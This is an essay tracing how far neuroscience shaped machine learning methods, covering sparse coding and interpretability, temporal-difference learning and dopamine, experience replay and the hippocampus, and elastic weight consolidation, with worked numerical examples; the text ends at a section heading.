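In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then in Cornell's psychology department, asked why simple cells have the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had found. They supposed that the visual system describes each image with as few active cells as possible. Their program learned a set of small patterns φᵢ, and described each patch of an image I as a sum of patterns in amounts aᵢ. It adjusted both to minimize

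E = Σ(I − Σaᵢφᵢ)² + λΣS(aᵢ)

The first term, summed over the pixels, measures how badly the description fits. The second term penalizes every active pattern, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One of the penalty functions they tried was the absolute value of a, |a|.

With this cost, weak patterns drop out completely. Take a single pattern of unit length whose match with the patch is x, and suppose that a can't be negative. The best amount is then

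a = max(0, x − λ/2)

If λ is 1, a match of 2 gives 1.5 and a match of 0.3 gives exactly zero, which is what a rectified unit with an offset computes.

Olshausen and Field trained the program on patches from photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns it learned were small striped patches, each at a particular place, angle and scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. This is a strong result for neuroscience because Olshausen and Field had not built those patterns into the program. For machine learning, the physiology supplied the problem, while the objective came from ideas about efficient coding and the statistics of images. Glorot and colleagues credit computational neuroscience with introducing sparsity, but statisticians were also working on it. Robert Tibshirani published a regression method with the |a| penalty in the same year as Olshausen and Field's paper.

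### Reading the units of a language model

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, have put sparse coding to a new use. Here a "neuron" is a unit in one of the ordinary layers between a transformer's attention layers. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the difficulty to the one neuroscientists face with the brain.

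The proposed remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity of the first. If x is the list of activations at one point in the language model, then

f = max(0, Wx + b)
x̂ = Vf + c
loss = |x − x̂|² + λΣfᵢ

The autoencoder's loss has the same two parts as Olshausen and Field's, one penalty for poor fit and another for activity. It differs mainly in calculating the amounts f in one step, whereas their program had to search for them. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features", many of which had an obvious meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. The method does draw on vision research, but it helps people examine language models after training and did not make the models capable.

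Researchers now disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, went further and argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Because the units in current models can be positive or negative, Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In one open model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job. Some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things only because they started with a simple pattern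 and extended it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Anthropic has published similar findings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which makes sense because it adds the word "John" in both cases. By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Hubel and Wiesel could find out what made a cell fire, but had no comparable way to determine what it contributed to the cat's behaviour.

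Even when individual neurons make sense, there may be too many to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

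*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in practical tests, single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The largest interpretability teams have become less interested in complete descriptions of either kind. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering for more immediate problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes this change partly to the need to investigate misbehaviour in models already in use.

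## Which came first, temporal-difference learning or the dopamine findings?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is one of the main algorithms in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. A program using it learns to predict future reward from the difference between its successive predictions. In recordings from the brain, the firing of cells that release the chemical dopamine closely matches that difference. People often cite this match as evidence that neuroscience contributed to AI, but it supports that claim only if the biology came first.

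### Conditioning and surprise

Leon Kamin's experiments in the late 1960s contradicted psychologists' assumption that an animal learns to connect a cue with food simply because the two keep occurring together. The experiments revealed an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that food follows a light, and the experimenter then presents the light and a sound together before the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, even though the sound and the food occur together every time.

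In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking by proposing that animals learn only when they are surprised. In a simplified form, their rule is

ΔV = α(R − ΣV)

where V is how strongly one cue predicts the reward, R is the size of the reward, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all the cues present. If the light already has a strength of 1 and the reward is 1, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the sound stays at zero. If both cues are new and α is 0.5, each gains 0.5 on the first trial, and from then on they share the prediction equally.

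Two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, had published essentially the same rule in 1960 as a way to train simple networks. Rescorla and Wagner got theirs from the behaviour of animals, but engineers did not need studies of animals to discover learning from errors.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it does not account for timing within a trial. It also cannot explain second-order conditioning. If a tone already predicts food, and a light then repeatedly comes before the tone without any food, the animal starts responding to the light too. The tone has become a kind of reward, which psychologists call a secondary reinforcer.

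### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, proposed in 1972 that each neuron seeks pleasure and avoids pain. In his theory, a neuron treats excitation as reward and inhibition as punishment, and it changes its synapses to get more excitation and less inhibition. This was a conjecture, since nobody had observed neurons doing this.

In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto was a postdoctoral researcher on a University of Massachusetts project to assess whether Klopf's idea had merit. Richard Sutton soon joined as a graduate student. Barto (2019) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* that they were first surprised to find hardly anyone in machine learning studying trial and error, although some researchers believed they were. A perceptron learns from the right answer, not from a reward that indicates only how good its action was.

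Psychologists had studied trial and error for much longer. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open with a simple action, such as pulling a loop of string. With practice, a cat's escape time might fall from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike concluded that when an action leads to satisfaction, an animal becomes more likely to repeat it in the same situation. Klopf's proposal applied this "law of effect" to single neurons.

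### How temporal-difference learning works

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) explained the method with the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. A conventional learner waits until Saturday to correct all the week's predictions. A temporal-difference learner corrects each prediction the next day, using the new prediction. If it predicted a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, it raises its prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

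In reinforcement learning, the prediction is the value V(s) of a situation s, meaning the total reward that the learner can expect from then on. After moving from s to a new situation s′ and receiving a reward r, the learner computes the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adds αδ to V(s). The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a cue comes at unpredictable times and a reward of 1 always follows it. All values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The value of the moment before the cue stays near zero, because most moments like it are not followed by a cue. When the cue appears, the error is V(cue) − 0. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 − V(cue).

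| Trial | Error at the cue | Error at the reward | V(cue) afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The error shrinks at the reward and grows at the cue. If the experimenter withholds the reward on the fifth trial, the error at the usual reward time is 0 − 0.9375 = −0.9375.

Suppose the cue has a value of 1 and a light starts to appear before it. On the first such trial, the error when the cue appears is V(cue) − V(light) = 1 − 0, so the light gains a value of 0.5 from the cue alone. This is second-order conditioning, and explaining it was one of the main reasons Sutton and Barto developed the method.

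Sutton used a board game to show why learning from a guess can be better than learning from the true outcome, even when that outcome will soon be known. In his example, a player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a new position leads to this bad one, but the player gets lucky and wins. The conventional method credits the new position with a win, while a TD method rates it as almost certainly bad, which is the better estimate. Sutton also proved that, for a simple class of problems, repeated training on a fixed set of examples leads TD learning to the predictions that would be right if the observed frequencies were the true ones. The conventional method instead fits the outcomes that happened to occur.

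Barto and Sutton's TD model of conditioning also made a new prediction. If the added cue in a blocking experiment starts earlier than the cue the animal already knows, the animal should learn about the added cue and lose some of its response to the old one. In 1987 James Kehoe and colleagues tested this prediction in rabbits and confirmed it.

### The monkey recordings

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and makes it hard for patients to start moving. To study the neurons' role in movement, Wolfram Schultz and Ranulfo Romo recorded from them in 1990 while monkeys reached into a box for pieces of apple, cookie or raisin. The firing had little to do with the movement. Many of the neurons fired when a monkey's hand touched food, but not when it touched the bare wire that usually held the food. When the sight and sound of the box opening signalled that food was available, the neurons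 came to fire at the opening instead.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, brought such recordings together with the TD algorithm. In the main task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on and then received a drop of fruit juice. The paper compared three conditions:

| Condition | When the light came on | When juice was due |
| --- | --- | --- |
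| Juice without warning | No light | Burst of firing |
| Juice after the learned light | Burst of firing | No change |
| Learned light, but the monkey erred and got no juice | Burst of firing | Firing fell below its normal rate |

These are the errors in the worked example. The drop in firing came more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. In another task, a second light came on one second before the signal to move, and the burst shifted to this earlier light. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts.

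To compare the neurons with the algorithm, Schultz and colleagues assumed that a neuron's firing rate equals its normal rate plus the prediction error, δ. They added the normal rate because δ can be negative but a firing rate can't. They also assumed that the brain represents a cue by a separate signal for each moment after it, and admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this. In their simulation, cues came at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60. As the model learned, the error moved from step 60 to step 10, and it dipped at step 60 when the reward was left out.

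One result did not fit the simple model. When juice came half a second early, the neurons fired as predicted, but they did not show the predicted dip in firing at the usual time. Theorists later repaired the model by assuming that an early reward cancels the remaining signals from the cue.

Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected the first paper applying the idea to primates seven times before it appeared in 1996. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues added evidence that dopamine bursts can cause learning. They ran a blocking experiment, in which a new cue is added to one that already predicts a reward, and used light to trigger a burst in rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of reward. The rats learned about the new cue, which they would normally have ignored.

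### Did psychology or engineering come first?

TD learning came first, so the dopamine findings cannot have inspired it. Sutton and Barto published a TD model of conditioning in 1981, applied the method to balancing a pole on a cart in 1983, and had the general theory by 1988. Recordings showing that dopamine responses shift from a reward to the cue that predicts it began to appear in 1990. Barto writes that he and others developed the algorithms in "total absence of any knowledge" of how dopamine neurons behave.

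Gershman argues that even animal behaviour only weakly inspired TD learning. Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning and a chapter they published in 1990 drew on much the same experiments, but only the chapter used the full TD algorithm. Gershman reasons that if the experiments had been a powerful source of ideas, they would have found the algorithm in 1981. Instead, they spent the intervening years working out what problem a reward-seeking machine has to solve, and the solution then gave them a better theory of animal behaviour.

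This underrates Sutton and Barto's 1981 model, which Sutton listed in 1988 among earlier proposals of TD methods as models of conditioning. The model already adjusted each connection according to how the output changed from one moment to the next. It did not yet define the prediction as a sum of future rewards, and that definition did come from thinking about the engineering problem. But Sutton and Barto already had the central idea when they were trying to explain conditioning. Schultz and colleagues also describe the algorithm as "originally inspired by behavioral data on how animals actually learn predictions".

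The project began with a hypothesis about neurons, which supports the case for neuroscience. Klopf, who proposed it, persuaded Barto and Sutton that learning from reward was a different problem from learning from right answers. This gave them a good question and a reason to pursue it, but his rule was not a TD rule, and he had no recordings to support it.

Engineers also reached the method without psychology. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of a later one. He did not link it to research on animal learning, and probably took the idea of improving an evaluation function from Claude Shannon's writing on computer chess. Nothing in Samuel's method forced the evaluation of the final position to reflect who had won, and the program sometimes got worse as it played itself. In 1977 Ian Witten published a rule now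 recognised as the simplest form of TD learning, as part of a controller for machines. Barto and Sutton came across it only in 1981.

Sutton wrote in 1988 that TD methods "borrow the same key idea from Samuel's work". According to Barto, he and Sutton did not fully appreciate the connection at first, so the debt was less direct than Sutton's wording suggests. They were also surprised to find that their method and Samuel's were both close to dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman invented in the 1950s to plan a series of decisions by working backwards from the end. Samuel and Bellman never cited each other. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins recalls that he found Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, by thinking of reinforcement learning as step-by-step dynamic programming and drawing on Sutton's 1988 method.

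TD learning would very probably exist without research on animals, since Samuel and Witten had each found a version of it. It is less clear whether anyone would have developed it into a general theory by 1988. The people who did were studying conditioning, so there is a strong case that psychology sped up the field, and a much weaker case that neuroscience did.

### The same test on distributional learning

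Ordinary TD learning predicts only an average. If a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, its value is 5, a reward that never occurs. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind published an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of future reward. For each action, it estimated the probabilities of 51 possible totals. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing network. The researchers presented the idea as a development of mathematical work from the 1970s and 1980s on decision problems, not as a finding about brains.

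Dabney and colleagues then asked whether dopamine neurons do something similar. A group of simple units can learn a distribution if they respond differently to good and bad surprises. Let a unit's learning rate be α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. With rewards of 0 and 10, its value settles where the two pulls balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

A unit that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises settles at a prediction of 5. An "optimistic" unit, which learns four times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones, settles at 8, and a "pessimistic" unit with the opposite ratio settles at 2. A reward of 5 is therefore lower than the optimistic unit's prediction and higher than the pessimistic unit's.

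They tested this on recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had made from mice for other studies, and published the results in 2020. In one task the mice received drops of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which was coming. Different dopamine neurons switched from below-normal to above-normal firing at different drop sizes, whereas they would all have switched at the same size if they carried the same error. Neurons that switched at larger drops also responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. In another task, with cues that signalled a 10, 50 or 90% chance of reward, some neurons responded to the 50% cue almost as they did to the 90% cue, and others almost as they did to the 10% cue.

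This is a clear case of convergence, because the algorithm was three years old and the neuroscientists who made the recordings had not been looking for the pattern. It also supports Gershman's point that people need a theory to know what to look for in such data. In 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues reported that two types of cell in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, represent the upper and lower parts of the reward distribution.

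### Is dopamine really a prediction error?

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the standard account. They proposed that animals learn backwards, by working out which events tend to come before a reward. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is worth explaining. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the model's memory of earlier events as fading more slowly when rewards are further apart. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times without any cue. A prediction error should stay the same or shrink as the mice get used to such rewards, but the dopamine response grew.

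Defenders of the TD account also gained new evidence in 2022. TD learning usually predicts that the error moves gradually back from the reward to the cue, through the moments in between. Early recordings had not shown this shift, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found it in mice.

In 2025, Lechun Qian and colleagues, including Gershman and Uchida, ran a more direct test. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When the extra rewards had their own cue, neither changed. ANCCR did not predict this difference, but a TD model did if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. In that model, unannounced rewards raise the value of the time before the cue, so the cue brings a smaller increase in value.

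*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that this conclusion is premature. If two cues lead to the same reward, the mice may come to treat them as partly the same thing. Every reward would then still follow some version of "the cue", which would protect what the mice had learned. The reply is reasonable, but each model now needs an added assumption about how the brain represents the situation to fit the result.

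Another finding is harder for the standard models to explain. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. If rewards come ten minutes apart, a mouse should learn ten times as much from each as it would if they came one minute apart, so an hour of training produces the same learning either way. A TD model with a fixed learning rate predicts more learning from more pairings of cue and reward. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, similarly found that behaviour depends on how much a cue reveals about when a reward will come, and that the dopamine response to cues reflects this too.

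These results are strong evidence against the simplest TD model of the brain, but weaker evidence against the idea that dopamine carries some kind of prediction error, because a theorist could let the learning rate grow with the time between rewards. The TD account still explains a great deal, but it is less secure than it looked in 2020. The results don't affect the algorithm's usefulness in machines.

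### What engineers gained

The match with dopamine came too late to help with the early successes of TD learning. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro combined TD learning with a neural network trained by backpropagation in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing itself. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for ordinary dynamic programming, yet later versions of TD-Gammon played close to the level of the best humans.

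Nobody seems to have changed the basic TD algorithm because of a dopamine recording, but the dopamine findings may still have given researchers confidence in reinforcement learning. Barto says he stuck with it for 40 years, despite sceptics, partly because of its connections with other fields, including neuroscience. But he had already worked on it for well over a decade when the dopamine connection emerged. The findings are more likely to have influenced DeepMind, which made reinforcement learning central from its founding in 2010, when the dopamine results were well known. Hassabis, who had trained as a neuroscientist, treats a match with the brain as a reason to persist with a method. We would need records of the company's early decisions to know how much this mattered.

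Large language models depend on TD errors much less than game-playing programs did. In their first and longest stage of training they learn to predict the next word of existing text, and the right answer is always available. Reinforcement learning comes later. OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT with a method called proximal policy optimization, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the final score of an unfinished answer. If the prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.4 after a word, the TD error is −0.2, which counts against that word. The method adds up the errors that follow each word:

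A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

A is how much training encourages or discourages the word, and λ sets how much the later errors count. If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and A is the final reward minus the prediction before the word. The calculation then no longer uses the change from one prediction to the next, which was the point of TD learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, to reason without a critic. The method samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are right, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for every word in a right answer and −1 for every word in a wrong one. This method uses no TD error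 and is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's rule, since it compares a whole trial's reward with what was expected.

Many other developers adopted DeepSeek's approach, because a critic takes a lot of computation to train and is often inaccurate on long chains of reasoning. But in April 2025 researchers at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved critic, and it scored 60.4 on a mathematics competition test, about ten points higher than they got with their best method without a critic. The leading American companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which approach they now use.

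## Did experience replay come from the hippocampus?

For 20 years after TD-Gammon's success at backgammon, researchers who combined reinforcement learning with neural networks on other problems often got bad players or weights that grew without limit, according to Parr's slides for a Duke University course, *DQN and Atari Games* (2025). DeepMind's deep Q-network ended this run of failures. It used experience replay, storing its past experiences and training on them again. Rats also replay recent experiences in the hippocampus, a brain region that mammals need to form many kinds of new memory. Hassabis has often used the deep Q-network as an example of AI learning from the brain.

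### The trouble with consecutive experiences

An agent playing a video game sees thousands of nearly identical screens in a row. Gradient descent works best when each batch of examples is a fair sample of the whole task, but a few seconds of play cover only a small part of it. Each update also changes weights that the network uses for other screens, so the network can forget what it learned earlier. Psychologists call this catastrophic interference. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to numbers and then to add two, and it forgot most of the first set of sums while learning the second.

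A reinforcement learner also affects its own training data. If it starts to prefer moving left, most of its new examples will come from the left of the screen, and if it then switches to the right, so will the examples. The network can swing back and forth or break down completely.

Experience replay changes the order in which the network learns:

1. In situation s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′.
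2. It stores (s, a, r, s′) in a memory, overwriting the oldest entry if the memory is full.
3. It draws a small batch of stored experiences at random.
4. For each one, it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Q is the network's estimate of the total reward that follows an action, the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and γ is the discount.
5. It adjusts the weights to reduce (y − Q(s, a))² and goes back to step 1.

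If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 2, the target is 2.8. Apart from the memory and the random draw, this is ordinary Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning.

### Lin's reasons

Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published experience replay in a 1991 conference paper, *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. He explained it fully a year later in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). His agents had to collect food and avoid four enemies in a simulated world of 25 by 25 squares. Existing methods used each experience once and threw it away. Lin thought this was wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage a robot, are expensive. Replay made his agents learn much faster, although agents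 without it mostly caught up eventually.

Lin's stated aim for experience replay was to speed up learning. *Replay in Deep Learning*, a 2021 review, says that Lin wanted to give the network independent examples, but that motive came later.

Lin compared replay to planning. In Sutton's Dyna method, which he based on dynamic programming and AI planning, an agent learns a model of its world and practises on imagined experiences. Lin pointed out that a collection of past experiences serves as a model, so the agent doesn't need to learn one. His references include several works on neural networks but no study of the hippocampus or sleep.

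Lin also recommended replaying a sequence backwards, so that information about a reward at the end reaches the earlier steps quickly. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson found that the rat hippocampus also replays a run in reverse just after the rat finishes it. Lin had the idea about 15 years earlier, so this is a clear case of convergence.

### Sleeping rats and two memory systems

The best-known evidence for replay in the brain came after Lin's papers. In *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded from 50 to 100 cells at once in the hippocampus of each of three rats. Many of these were "place cells", which fire when the rat is in a particular spot. The rats slept for about 20 minutes, ran for food, then slept for about another 20 minutes. Pairs of cells that had fired together during the run, because their spots overlapped, fired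 together more in the second sleep than in the first. Pairs whose spots didn't overlap showed no such increase. The effect decayed with a time constant of about 12 minutes. Wilson and McNaughton suggested that the hippocampus was playing memories back to the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which gradually stored them.

In 1971 David Marr proposed a theory related to hippocampal replay, and in 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that place cells that were active while a rat was awake fired more when it later slept. So Lin could have heard of something like replay in the brain, but nothing in his papers suggests that he had.

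McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, asked why the brain would need two memory systems. They started from patients such as H.M. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampal system, he could form almost no new memories of events. He also lost memories from shortly before the operation but kept older ones. In rats, hippocampal damage within a day of an experience could wipe out the memory, while later damage did much less harm.

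Their explanation relied on artificial networks. In one simulation, a network that had already learned about various animals and plants was trained on the penguin, a bird that swims but can't fly. Training on the penguin alone damaged what the network had learned about other animals. When the penguin was mixed with the old examples, learning took longer but did little harm. McClelland and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them, so that the neocortex can learn slowly from a mixture of old and new.

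The evidence for two systems was biological, but the argument for mixing came largely from catastrophic interference in artificial networks. An engineer who took the idea of mixing from this theory would therefore be drawing partly on earlier research on artificial networks.

### The deep Q-network

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) tested the deep Q-network on 49 Atari games. The system received only the pixels and the score, and used a convolutional network to estimate the value of each joystick action. The team trained a separate copy on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, storing the latest million frames in memory and training on batches of 32 experiences. The deep Q-network beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score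 on 29. It did very badly at games that require long-term planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Mnih and colleagues also added a "target network", an older copy of the network that computes the targets in step 4. Without it, each update shifts the targets as well as the predictions, and the errors can feed on themselves. The team tested both additions in shorter runs of 10 million frames, and Parr reproduces the scores:

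| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay was clearly essential to this system. On Breakout, replay alone raised the score about 80-fold, and it helped more than the target network on every game except Seaquest. But the ablation measures how much reusing and shuffling experiences helped, not whether it mattered that the brain does something similar.

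A year later, Mnih and other colleagues replaced experience replay with a method that no animal could use. They ran 16 copies of a game in parallel, so the network learned from many different situations at once and no longer needed a memory of past ones. Their actor-critic algorithm, A3C, beat the best previous Atari results in half the training time, using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

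### When the hippocampus entered the story

DeepMind had already described the deep Q-network in 2013, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The paper used the same replay procedure but credited it only to Lin and cited no brain research. It named neural fitted Q-learning as perhaps the most similar earlier work. Martin Riedmiller, one of the paper's co-authors, had published that method in 2005, and it also trains a network repeatedly on stored experiences.

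The 2015 paper called replay "biologically inspired" and cited the theory of complementary learning systems, a review of hippocampal replay, and Lin. Its new co-authors included Hassabis and the neuroscientist Dharshan Kumaran. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post published with the paper, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called replay "neurobiologically inspired". Kumaran told R&D World that the theory of complementary learning systems had inspired parts of the network. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories of the brain's memory systems had "directly inspired" experience replay.

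Experience replay did not come from research on the hippocampus. Lin published the method before the 1995 theory existed, and for other reasons. Hippocampal research might still have influenced DeepMind's decision to use it. Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, and the 2015 paper lists him among the people who conceived the project, so he may have encouraged the team to try replay before 2013. But the team also had Lin's paper, Riedmiller's experience and a good statistical reason to shuffle the data, and these were enough. The documents fit better with the view that biology was a later interpretation of the method, or at most an encouragement to try it.

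DeepMind (2019) later made the more modest claim that AI researchers discovered the benefits of replay "in parallel" with neuroscientists. *Learning offline*, a 2021 review, similarly dates replay in machine learning to long before the Atari results, and says that closer parallels with the brain emerged only after researchers combined it with deep networks.

The parallels are still loose. The deep Q-network picks single steps at random, each with equal probability, while the hippocampus replays whole sequences at high speed and favours some over others. According to *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020), the hippocampus often replays events in the order the animal's internal model predicts, which may differ from the order they happened in.

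### Choosing what to replay

Prioritised replay, which Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2015, favours surprising experiences. If δᵢ is the prediction error for experience i, the program draws it with probability

P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / Σ|δₖ|^α

A small constant added to each error ensures that every experience can be drawn. With α = 0, all experiences are equally likely to be drawn. With α = 0.5, an experience with an error of 4 is twice as likely to be drawn as one with an error of 1. Drawing some experiences more often distorts the sample, so the program makes smaller updates for those experiences. Prioritizing experiences this way improved the deep Q-network on 41 of 49 games and raised its median score from 48% to 106% of a human player's.

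*Biological Blueprints for Next Generation AI Systems* (2019) says that the link between hippocampal replay and novelty inspired prioritised experience replay. Schaul and his colleagues did cite findings that rodents replay rewarding or surprising experiences more often. But they also cited prioritised sweeping, a planning method that Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993. It starts by updating the situations whose values are likely to change most.

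DeepMind's Atari papers suggest that the idea of replaying some experiences more than others came first from machine learning. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues proposed replaying the experiences from which the network could learn most, and cited only prioritised sweeping, a reinforcement learning method. In 2015 they added a citation to a study of rats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) is more careful than *Biological Blueprints*. It notes that replay in the brain is not uniform and that engineers have explored non-uniform replay, but does not say that one led to the other. Ideas have certainly gone from machine learning to neuroscience. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw calculated which memories a reinforcement learner would gain most from replaying, and used the answer to explain patterns of replay in rats.

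### Elastic weight consolidation

The case for neuroscience's influence is stronger for elastic weight consolidation, which protects a network's old knowledge without storing old examples. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published the method in 2017. They started from evidence that learning enlarges some synapses in mice and that the change can last for months, and from models in which synapses become harder to alter. They wanted to protect a network's important weights in the same way.

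After training on task A, the program records each weight, wᵢᴬ, and estimates its importance, Fᵢ. While learning task B, it minimizes

L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢᴬ)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is large if a small change in the weight would greatly change the network's answers on task A. Hassabis and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

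Suppose that two weights both equal 1 after task A, and that task B has a loss of w²/2 for each, so it would prefer both to be 0. The compromise is

w = λF/(1 + λF)

If λF is 9 for the first weight and 1/9 for the second, the weights end at 0.9 and 0.1. The network keeps the weight needed for the old task and uses the other for the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Ordinary training ruined performance on the first task, while training with their penalty largely preserved it. They also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. It never learned to play more than one at a time with ordinary training. The penalty allowed it to learn several, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have.

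Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the problem and a general solution from biology, but their formula came from statistics. They treated what the network had learned from task A as prior knowledge for task B, and used a standard approximation to turn this into a penalty. This is still a better example of influence than replay, because their argument started from synapses and led to a design choice. Friedemann Zenke and colleagues, who also worked on models of synapses, published a similar method the same year.

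Elastic weight consolidation has not held up very well. Ferenc Huszár showed that, with three or more tasks, the published version counts the earliest ones too heavily. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that it still worked in practice. A more serious problem appeared in 2019, when Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias taught networks the ten digits two at a time. When the network was given the pair each digit came from, elastic weight consolidation got about 99% right. When it had to choose among all ten digits, it got about 20%, no better than a network with no protection against forgetting, because it recognized only the last pair. Replaying artificial examples of the earlier digits gave about 91%.

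### Replay and forgetting now

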